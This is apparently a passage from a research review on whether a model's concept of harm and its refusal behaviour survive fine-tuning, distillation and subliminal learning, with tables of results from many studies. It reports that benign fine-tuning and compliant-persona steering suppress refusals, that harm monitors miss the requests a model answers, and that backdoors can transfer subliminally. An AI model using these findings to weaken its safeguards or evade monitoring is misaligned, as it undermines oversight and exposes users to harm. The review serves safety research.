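| Gemma 3 12B | 7% | 18–24% | 0.42–0.94 | 0.33–0.37 | 1.03–1.13 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1% | 12–48% | 0.46–0.93 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.97–1.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1% | 13–36% | 0.51–0.85 | 0.35–0.49 | 0.97–1.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 13–22% | 0.88–0.99 | 0.57–0.76 | 1.00–1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 11–22% | 0.78–0.91 | 0.41–0.50 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 1% | 54–84% | none | 0.23–0.26 | 0.98–1.05 |
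| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 3% | 41–71% | none | 0.32–0.41 | 1.02–1.07 |

The old probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in every fine-tuned model as in the original when applied at the request's last token. At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in the weakened models and 0.87 in the intact ones. For each original model, every weakened version retained less at that token than every intact version. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between retention and the rise in compliance was −0.87.

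At the template, scores for harmful requests consistently moved towards the harmless side, while scores for harmless requests stayed where they were. In the weakened models, the gap between the mean scores for harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 0.53 of its original size, and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives 0.41, close to the median retention. At the original threshold, the template probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in these models, while the request probe missed at most 3%.

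The harmful requests that a weakened model answered had moved furthest toward the harmless ones at the template. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the answered harmful requests had a median of 0.39 at the template, compared with 0.62 for the refused ones. At the request's last token, the answered ones still scored 0.95. The original model's template scores poorly predicted which requests the weakened model would answer, with AUCs of only 0.45 to 0.68, so a developer can't find future failures just by looking for the original model's borderline cases.

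Both the training data and the random seed affected how much fine-tuning weakened refusal. With LoRA, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 versions of the seven main models (every model except Qwen3-30B-A3B). Fine-tuning on MedQA weakened it in none, and fine-tuning on GSM8K weakened it only in OLMo 2. With the same model and dataset, changing the seed changed compliance by up to 26 percentage points.

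#### How far the result extends

Fine-tuning inevitably causes some change at the template's last token, because the model computes the first token of its answer there and is being trained on new answers. As a control, Cao and colleagues trained a probe for request length, which kept 0.72 of its separation at the template in the intact models and 0.58 in the weakened ones. The harm probe kept more than the length probe in the intact models and less in the weakened ones, so a general disturbance cannot explain the whole pattern. When the researchers trained new harm probes on the weakened models, retention at the template rose from 0.38 to 0.67, which suggests that part of the old probes' loss came from a change in how the model represents the information.

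The near-perfect recognition scores depend partly on the choice of prompts, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from new collections, the weakened models had a median retention of 0.84 at the request's last token and 0.46 at the template. Even in the original models, the request probes caught only 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests at the old threshold. Recognition survived much better than refusal, but a monitor using the old probe and threshold could still miss many harmful requests.

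The difference between positions may also help explain why Duan's probes, which read the last token of the formatted prompt, failed so often after fine-tuning. Duan's harmfulness probes had a median AUC of 0.946, and a probe with that AUC would drop to about 0.73 if it kept only 38% of its separation. The AUC of Cao and colleagues' probes started so close to 1 that it never fell below 0.981 at the template.

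None of the five datasets was designed to teach safety, but a developer would normally include safety training when building a successor. The results therefore apply most directly to customers who adapt a chat model to their own data. The study also covers only supervised fine-tuning. It doesn't show that the change at the template causes the loss of refusal, although the timing is compatible with a causal role. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template had already fallen to 0.50 after 200 training examples, when compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points.

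### How the training method shapes refusal

A developer who does include safety training still has to choose a method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning used example answers. A second method added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, and ORPO, a form of preference training, used pairs of better and worse answers. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of harmful prompts, most of them disguised, that drew an unsafe answer. The second is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused:

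| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 34% / 60% | 31% / 36% | 7% / 62% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 7% / 43% | 8% / 1% | 4% / 24% |
| ORPO | 1% / 34% | 0% / 32% | 4% / 32% |

Training with ORPO led to the fewest unsafe answers, but some of its advantage may come from its data. It used 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000, of which 16,000 were ordinary instructions.

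The methods also produced different refusal directions from the same base model. In all three model families, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. Changing the training method may therefore change the internal mechanism of refusal, even if the successor refuses just as often.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared what they call *recognition layers*, where harmful and harmless prompts differ most, with *execution layers*, whose activations have the greatest effect on refusal. Strengthening the refusal direction at the recognition layers reduced unsafe answers to disguised requests more than strengthening it at the execution layers. The reductions were 19 and about 5 percentage points, respectively, in the Gemma model trained with reasoning, and 27 and 11 points in the supervised Qwen3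 model. In the Qwen3 model, however, the stronger intervention at the recognition layers also cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 59% to 30%.

These results would fit a model that registers harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. They don't show that any of the models recognised a particular request as harmful and then answered it, because the researchers identified the recognition layers from average differences between sets of prompts. In one of their examples, a prompt asked the Llama model trained with reasoning for social media posts hinting that a public figure had joined the January 6 crowd. The model wrote that the request was for creative content and therefore safe, then complied. If its written reasoning reflects how it processed the request, this model failed to recognise the harm, rather than recognising it and complying anyway.

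### One refusal direction or several?

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) identifies several directions that affect refusal independently of one another, rather than the single direction per layer described so far. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computes separate directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts were unsafe, while others lacked necessary information or required something the model could not do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

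Yet adding any of these directions changed how often the models refused by about the same amount, for both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to one kind. Suppressing the safety direction removed most safety refusals but left some of the others. A single direction can therefore control refusal without accounting for every mechanism behind it. A successor that refuses as often as its predecessor may be relying on different ones.

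Some of the shared part also appears when a model declines because it doesn't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four matched prompts: an unanswerable prompt, an unsafe prompt, and a similar but answerable counterpart to each. The unanswerable prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number, and the unsafe one for a real person's private number. For each kind of refusal, they computed a direction from the difference between the refused prompts and their counterparts. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models.

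Son and colleagues also report that each unit-length direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the axis halfway between the two. This adds no independent evidence, because the component follows from the cosine similarity c as √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.92 for c = 0.70.

The researchers also trained a probe to detect unsafe prompts, and it distinguished unanswerable prompts from their answerable counterparts with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on unanswerable prompts reached only 58% to 63% on unsafe ones, where chance is 50%. The researchers suggest that both kinds of refusal share an early process that commits the model to refusing, and that later layers specify the reason.

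Safety refusals and knowledge refusals can interfere with each other during training. When Son and colleagues taught models safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second, the models lost general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. The reverse order largely avoided this. Training a successor to admit ignorance less often might also weaken its safety refusals, but Son and colleagues didn't test this.

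A refusal signal may also have no effect if another part of the model overrides it. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) strengthened a direction associated with a compliant persona in two chat models. Refusals fell from 97% to 2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69% to 32% in Qwen2.5-7B, although over half of Llama's answers were incoherent. Removing the persona direction at certain late layers restored refusals, but removing a random direction did not. The persona direction was far from the exact opposite of the refusal direction, so strengthening it did not simply cancel the refusal direction. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona affects whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. A successor trained to have a more compliant personality might therefore refuse less even if its harm and refusal directions were unchanged. But the experiment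 used an artificially strengthened persona, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

### Testing recognition and refusal separately

After Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Ministral-8B on Code-Alpaca, it complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The original model's probe for harm still had an AUC of 0.9992 at the request's last token, and its separation was 1.03 times the original. A developer who checked only this probe would conclude that the notion of harm had carried over and might miss that the model no longer refused most of these requests.

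The researchers recommend reporting the old probe's result alongside the refusal rate. If the model still recognises harm but refuses less often, the developer needs to restore the link between recognition and refusal rather than teach the distinction again. The template probe is more closely related to behaviour, but it can't replace testing the model's answers either. On this probe, some Qwen3-32B versions kept up to 0.76 of their separation even though their refusals had weakened, while five Gemma versions kept only 0.42 to 0.50 even though compliance had risen by at most 8 points. The probe can rank fine-tuned versions of the same model, but its score can't be converted into a compliance rate.

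An operator could instead let a recognition monitor block requests that the successor no longer refuses. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) concludes that such monitors do no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false-alarm rate. It cites a study by Karne in which safety classifiers and internal monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times more often than answered ones, apparently because explicit wording triggers both flags and refusals. A monitor with this weakness would miss many of the harmful requests that the model answers, which is where it is most needed. In Cao and colleagues' weakened models, the probe still scored answered requests nearly as high as refused ones at the request's last token, but the answered requests were mostly direct ones from collections used to train the probe.

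*HARC* (2026) tries to repair the link between recognising harm and refusing, using a fine-tuning method that couples the harm and refusal directions in both the prompt and the response. It reports improved safety without a loss of general ability. To protect successor models, the coupling would also have to survive later fine-tuning on data such as Alpaca.

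## What does a distilled student inherit from its teacher?

A fine-tuned successor can get its concept of harm from its starting model or from its new training examples. In distillation, those examples come from a teacher model, which may have a different concept of harm. The student could learn the teacher's concept, keep its original one, or lose part of the original without learning the teacher's. Developers usually choose a teacher for its skill at tasks such as mathematics, so any effect on safety is often a by-product.

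### Four forms of distillation

The simplest form of distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote, as DeepSeek did with its R1 students. The developer needs the teacher's answers but not its weights. However, a single answer reveals little about how close the teacher's decision was. If a teacher refuses a borderline request 60% of the time, one sampled answer is either a refusal or a full reply, and neither shows that the request was borderline.

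A student can instead learn to match the teacher's output probabilities. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers call these probabilities soft labels, and the tokens of a finished text hard labels. Training usually minimises the KL divergence between the two models:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p is the teacher's distribution, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens v. Suppose the teacher begins its answer with "Sorry" with probability 0.6 and "Sure" with probability 0.4, while the student's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.31. It is zero only if the two distributions match.

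A third form of distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's internal activations at chosen layers, using a learned map if their activation vectors differ in length. This is the most direct way to copy a concept, but it requires access to the teacher's internals.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and training moves its next-token probabilities at every position towards the teacher's. Developers often use the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which penalises the student for favouring tokens with low probability under the teacher. The method can correct mistakes that never occur in the teacher's own writing. If a student tends to start complying with a harmful request, it can learn from the teacher's probabilities how to continue from there, for instance by breaking off.

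Developers also combine these forms. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B learned from a much larger Qwen3 model through both off-policy and on-policy distillation, according to Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*

### Matching outputs without matching concepts

One might expect a student that reproduces its teacher's probabilities to develop the teacher's concepts as well. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that this depends on how one measures the match. They study models that turn their last activation f(x) for an input x into probabilities using a list of weights g(y) for each possible output y:

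p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

A language model gives each token y a logit f(x) · g(y), where f(x) is the model's last activation on input x and g(y) is the token's weight vector. An earlier theorem shows that if two models assign exactly equal probabilities on every input, and their activations and weights span all available dimensions, then f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A. A linear probe with weights w on the first model then gives the same output as a probe with weights Aᵀw on the second, because w · A f′(x) = (Aᵀw) · f′(x). If a student matched its teacher under these conditions, every concept that a linear probe can read from the teacher's last activation would be just as readable in the student's.

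Real students only come close to their teachers, and two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence although no linear map brings their activations close together. Nielsen and colleagues therefore use a different measure, the logit distance d. Let u(x) be the teacher's list of logits, shifted so that they add up to zero, and u′(x) the student's. Then d² is the average of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖² over the inputs. A small logit distance does guarantee similar activations:

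mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

The mean canonical correlation is 1 if the two models' activations are linear transformations of each other. Each activation has m entries, and μ is the variance of the teacher's logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. A companion theorem shows that if a linear probe reads a single concept exactly from the teacher, the best probe on the student has an error of at most a constant times d².

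An example with three possible outputs shows why the two measures disagree:

| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Student | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The student has swapped B and C. The squared logit distance is 9.7, but the KL divergence is only 0.0018 because it weights each discrepancy by the output's probability. In a model with only two outputs, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping them would give the same logit distance but a KL divergence of 1.76, about a thousand times larger. An activation that favours B over C may differ a great deal from one that favours C over B, but KL training barely penalises the student for getting the order wrong.

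KL divergence does limit the logit distance d if every output has a probability of at least τ. In that case, d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 0.00001, so the multiplier is at least 53 million and the guarantee is useless in practice.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference on generated pictures of birds from 33 classes. Each picture also had one of 33 attribute values, such as a particular crest colour. They trained teachers on both, distilled students from the teachers' class predictions, and then checked whether linear classifiers could read the attribute from each model's activations:

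| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit difference | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit difference | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of 0.03, so the KL students matched the teacher's labels but lost nearly all of its attributes. The theorem may not be the whole explanation, because KL training apparently also minimised its own objective poorly. The logit students ended up with a lower KL divergence than the KL students did. On CIFAR-100, a set of ordinary photographs, the gap was smaller, with canonical correlations of 0.52 for the KL students and about 0.77 for the others.

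It is uncertain how far this applies to harm in language models, a question the researchers leave to future work. Their theorems cover only the last activation, while harm probes often read earlier layers. A student language model also usually starts distillation with pretrained weights that already represent harm, so it may have its own representation of harm even if it doesn't acquire the teacher's.

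### Do the student's features resemble the teacher's?

KL training can align a student's features with its teacher's, but doesn't guarantee it. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image models that differed only in their targets, with one student learning from the teacher's probabilities and the other from the correct labels. They compared features using CKA, which measures whether two models treat the same inputs as similar. The distilled students' features were closer to the teacher's, and it took a much smaller share of the training data to make them so.

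This is compatible with the bird experiment because CKA summarises the whole set of features. A student can resemble its teacher overall while lacking one concept that accounts for little of the variation.

For language models, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, compared which combinations of words drive the output. For example, "green" and "hand" together can suggest a beginner, which neither word does alone. To measure such an interaction, the researchers hide words and record the model's score v for the correct answer:

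I = v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

Larger combinations follow the same pattern. The researchers measured how much the strongest 10% of interactions in the teacher overlapped with the strongest 10% in the student. Two random selections would share 10%. Students from three model families shared 20% to 22% with their teachers before distillation, and 21% to 32% after distillation by six methods. No method was best in every case. Training on the teacher's written outputs raised the overlap from 20% to 27% in a small GPT-2 model, but left it almost unchanged in LLaMA-7B.

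So even in the most similar student, the strong interactions were mostly different from its teacher's. The starting figures are for students with no further training, so some of the increase may come from the training data rather than the teacher. None of these interactions specifically concerned harm, but the result fits Tsatsos's finding that harm probes from base models still worked on the R1 students, which suggests that a student's concepts come largely from its starting weights.

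### Safety in the DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek gave R1 safety training, which Yamaguchi and colleagues report included reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. They found no documented safety training for R1's distilled students, which DeepSeek made by supervised fine-tuning alone.

The order of R1's training stages may affect what its students inherited. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes four stages: fine-tuning on worked examples, reinforcement learning for reasoning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 selected samples, and a last round of reinforcement learning that added rewards for safety. An intermediate version of R1 generated the reasoning samples for the third stage. If these are the same 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train the students, as the matching number suggests, the students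 learned from text written before R1 received its safety rewards and are unlikely to have inherited the effects of the last stage.

Tests in 2025 found a loss of safety in the largest student, which DeepSeek built on Meta's chat model Llama 3.3 70B. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, gave both models and R1 unsafe tasks and measured the percentage of safe responses:

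| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1 student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of regulations and company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Targeted phishing | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student did worse than its starting model, Llama, on all four tests and worse than its teacher on two of them. It fully answered slightly fewer of XSTest's safe prompts than Llama did (94.8% versus 96.8%), so it hadn't simply become more willing to answer. In the first test, Llama was over 20 percentage points safer than the student in some categories, including security risks, but the student was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

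Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, found a similar shift across all six R1 students. On average, the students refused 59.4% of risky Chinese questions and the comparison models refused 60.7%, but refusals changed in opposite directions on different topics. On questions about discrimination, they fell in all six pairs, from an average of 30% to 24%. On questions that the benchmark classes as violating social values, they rose in five of six, from an average of 83% to 85%. The share of harmful replies fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, so the students were safer on that measure.

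The paper treats these figures as a comparison before and after distillation, but the comparison models are all chat models. DeepSeek trained at least two of the students, the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama models, from base models, which have no chat training. For these two, the result suggests that distillation may have taught refusal. The 8B student never had Llama's safety training, yet it refused 59.4% of the questions, compared with 60.7% for Llama's own chat model. Some of this ability may have existed before distillation, since base models can also refuse.

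The R1 students also share habits that probably come from the teacher's text. R1 and its students write out their reasoning before they answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, for some harmful prompts, the first sentence of this reasoning determined whether the 8B Llama student would refuse. In one case, the student consistently refused if the sentence described someone asking how to commit identity theft, but nearly always complied if it described an attempt to work out how the crime could be committed. The same openings had broadly the same effects on the 7B Qwen student, which has a different base model but the same teacher.

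The researchers suggest that both students inherited this association from R1. However, other reasoning models might respond to the two kinds of opening in the same way, and testing a model with a different teacher would help rule this out. If the association did come from R1, the students inherited a link between a style of reasoning and an outcome. This differs from inheriting R1's view of which requests are harmful, because near-identical descriptions of the same request led to opposite results.

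### Distilling on harmless data

A teacher that refuses harmful requests gives its student little protection if the distillation data contain no such requests. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues distilled three small chat models from larger chat models in the same families (*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, September 2026). They used Dolly's general instructions and gave equal weight to the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities.

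They also varied the prompt template, the format in which a model receives a conversation. One version included the family's usual markers for the user's and the model's turns, and the other contained plain text. All the tests in the table used the usual markers. It shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer:

| Student | Test | Before distillation | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat markers |
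|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 27 | 27 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12 | 30 | 40 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16 | 19 | 51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36 | 35 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 18 | 18 | 31 |

Distillation with chat markers made every student less safe on both SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without a teacher, gave SORRY-Bench results within about two points of those from distillation. On HarmBench, the distilled Llama and Gemma students were less safe than the fine-tuned ones. This loss of safety resembles what Cao and colleagues found after fine-tuning on harmless examples, and training on the teacher's probabilities did not prevent it.

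The refusal direction also changed. Its cosine similarity to the original was 0.97 to 0.99 after distillation on plain text, but 0.53 to 0.75 after distillation with chat markers. With chat markers, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction also shrank, by more than half in Gemma. The researchers computed the direction using harmless prompts from Dolly, the same collection they had trained the student on, so part of the change may reflect a shift in how the student handles familiar prompts rather than in how it responds to harmful ones.

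#### Does plain text protect refusal?

The plain-text students seem to have kept their refusals mainly in the chat format, which their training did not touch. When Budathoki and colleagues repeated SORRY-Bench without the chat markers, the students gave harmful answers more often than the original models. The rate rose from 35% in the original to 51% in the student for Llama, from 20% to 41% for Gemma and from 45% to 58% for Qwen. A developer who follows the paper's suggestion to distil on plain text and deploy with chat markers should test both formats.

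The researchers also gave teacher and student different formats, to find out which one mattered:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 30% | 19% |
| Plain | Chat | 11% | 17% |
| Chat | Plain | 13% | 18% |
| Chat | Chat | 40% | 51% |

The large losses occurred only when the student and teacher used the same format, and changing the student's format alone made little difference. These results seem to conflict with the paper's conclusion that the student's format is the main cause. A student may learn less from a teacher that reads the text in a different format, and so keep more of its old behaviour.

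### Passing safety on deliberately

Distillation can also start from a teacher chosen for its safety. Sam and colleagues found that safety material in pretraining improves how a model later represents harm, but few developers can afford to repeat pretraining for every model. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer this benefit from SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten dangerous web pages as safe explanations, refusals and moral lessons.

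Their first student was SmolLM2, an ordinarily pretrained model of the same size. In on-policy distillation, it continued prompts from SafeLM's safety data and learned from the teacher's probabilities for its own text. To preserve its other abilities, the researchers also trained it on instructions with example answers. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K's mathematical word problems and measured the average share of harmful answers on four tests:

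| Model | Harmful answers before GSM8K | After GSM8K | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, chat version | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student, SafeLM's written text | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student, on-policy, ordinary teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Student, on-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

All the students seemed safe before the mathematics training, but afterwards only the one with both a safety-pretrained teacher and on-policy supervision had kept most of its safety. On-policy supervision alone does not explain this result, because the student in the fourth row also had it, but from an ordinary teacher that had learned safety only after pretraining. The student that kept most of its safety also avoided SafeLM's poor general accuracy.

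The researchers' explanation is that the teacher can correct the student where the student itself goes wrong. They examined places where the original SmolLM2 had produced harmful words. On-policy distillation lowered the probability of those words almost to SafeLM's level, while training on SafeLM's text lowered it much less. However, they show only five words, which they chose because both SafeLM and the on-policy student strongly suppressed them.

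The method worked less well across model families. Models from different families often split the same text into different tokens, so their probabilities cannot be compared directly. The researchers grouped tokens that cover the same stretch of text and combined their probabilities before comparing them. After the mathematics training, the rate of harmful answers was 11.6% in a 3B Llama student and 11.9% in an 8B one, compared with 18.7% and 16.7% after ordinary safety training. With a simpler method that paired tokens by position, the 3B student's rate was 23.6%, worse than without distillation.

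Harmful training data removed the student's advantage over ordinary safety training. When unsafe examples made up 10% of the later training data, the SmolLM2 student gave harmful answers to 51% of test questions, compared with 57% after ordinary safety training. At 20% or more, the two did about equally badly, but SafeLM's chat version gave harmful answers to only 23% of questions at the 20% level.

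The student therefore inherited part of SafeLM's resistance to retraining. These tests measure behaviour, so they don't show whether the student acquired SafeLM's representation of harm or connected its own more stably to refusal.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass a trait to a student through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, known as subliminal learning, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They remove every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. The student then names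 cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the student and teacher having the same starting weights. They proved that, under suitable conditions, training such a student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher's weights. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its liking for cats is b. The teacher is the starting model with b raised by 1, which also raises its output on number prompts by 1. A student with the same starting weights can match this output through any changes to a and b that add up to 1. Gradient descent adjusts weights in proportion to their effect on the error, so it raises both by 0.5. The student therefore acquires half of the teacher's added liking for cats from numbers alone. In an unrelated model, the number outputs might depend on weights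 that don't affect its liking for cats, and then nothing would transfer.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, which supported this account. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also assumes that teacher and student must be the same model. It proposes that the teacher's instruction has nearly the same effect as a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations, and that the student learns to reproduce this vector.

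#### Is the effect an artefact of low-rank training?

Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

In LoRA fine-tuning, the rank r limits how complex the change to the weights can be, and α scales its size. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Each transferred more weakly at ranks below or above its best, and neither transferred when the researchers trained all the weights.

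Inheritance also depended on the system prompt, a general instruction placed before the conversation. A rank-32 student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 13% when the system prompt was empty, close to the original model's 9%. A test in the wrong format could therefore miss an inherited trait, just as a test with chat markers could miss the damage in Budathoki and colleagues' plain-text students.

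Other results contradict the claim that LoRA is necessary. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) adds a steering vector to the teacher instead of giving it an instruction, and reports transfer even when training changes all of the student's weights. The effect also appeared with plain gradient descent, after enough training settings were tried.

#### Transfer between different models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested the two supposed requirements for transfer, shared initialisation and LoRA, and found that neither is necessary. They used small base models whose pretraining they could compare in detail, mainly Pythia-160M. Transfer also occurred when they trained all of Pythia's weights with plain gradient descent, which needed a much higher learning rate than the usual method. Nief and colleagues may therefore have missed transfer under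 full fine-tuning because of their training settings, though they studied larger chat models.

For each combination of models, Tang and colleagues trained many students with different settings on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal. Control students learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and how much the typical student in that group gained over its own control:

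| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in this group, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance cannot explain any of these rows. Where both initial weights and data order differed, 5,010 students beat every control. Random relabelling produced more than 586 such students only 5% of the time. Transfer therefore does not require a shared origin, although a shared origin makes a large difference. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

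Sharing an origin with the teacher gave students less of an advantage in on-policy distillation, where the student wrote ordinary text without references to animals and the teacher supplied probabilities. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. In the smaller experiments that varied initialisation and data, students that were the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage.

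The transfer is easier to explain in this case because the teacher's probabilities covered animal words, even though the text mentioned no animals. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded animal names, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply, though not to zero. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Filtering the text alone is therefore a weak safeguard when the student also receives probabilities.

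When a student trains on number sequences written by its teacher, part of the signal lies in how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so their order seems to matter more in some models than in others.

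### Dispositions and concepts

These experiments mostly show that dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way, transfer from teacher to student. A student that comes to favour bears could presumably already represent them. Training on the numbers made it name bears more often but gave it no examples of what counts as a bear. Similarly, a teacher might make a student more or less inclined to refuse without passing on its view of which requests are harmful. The student would then apply the new inclination to the requests it considers harmful.

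The steering-vector account fits this distinction because adding the same vector to every activation can strengthen a general tendency but doesn't specify the cases in which it should apply. The student would learn the teacher's boundary only if the training signal distinguished the requests on which the two models disagree. Dolly's harmless instructions are unlikely to provide that signal, but the safety prompts that Shang and colleagues used might.

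However, students can sometimes inherit more than dispositions. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports subliminal transfer of capabilities and of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a trigger. Some of these were designed to be absent from the student's base model, and the study found that transfer went beyond what a steering vector could reproduce. Transfer was stronger for a capability the student already had. Like the boundary of a harm concept, a backdoor determines which inputs lead to a behaviour, but the study did not test whether a teacher's notion of harm can transfer this way.

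A teacher's behaviour in tests is also a poor predictor of what its student will inherit. Tang and colleagues used documents written in the first person to make some teachers like bears, and documents in the third person for others. The first-person documents produced a stronger preference in the teacher but a weaker one in the student. Two teachers that refuse equally often might likewise affect their students differently, depending on how each learned to refuse.

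## Do separately trained models share a notion of harm?

A successor trained from scratch inherits no weights, so any notion of harm it has comes from its own training and is represented in its own coordinates. Researchers have to translate one model's coordinates into the other's before they can apply the old model's harm direction to the new model, or even measure the angle between the two models' harm directions.

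### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason to expect that a translation between models exists. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, text and pictures are the shadows, and a model that predicts them well would have to represent the events behind them.

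The argument for convergence is that the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A large model is more likely than a small one to find the best of these, and networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. If this holds for harm, any model good enough at predicting text about weapons, fraud and abuse would represent that material in much the same way.

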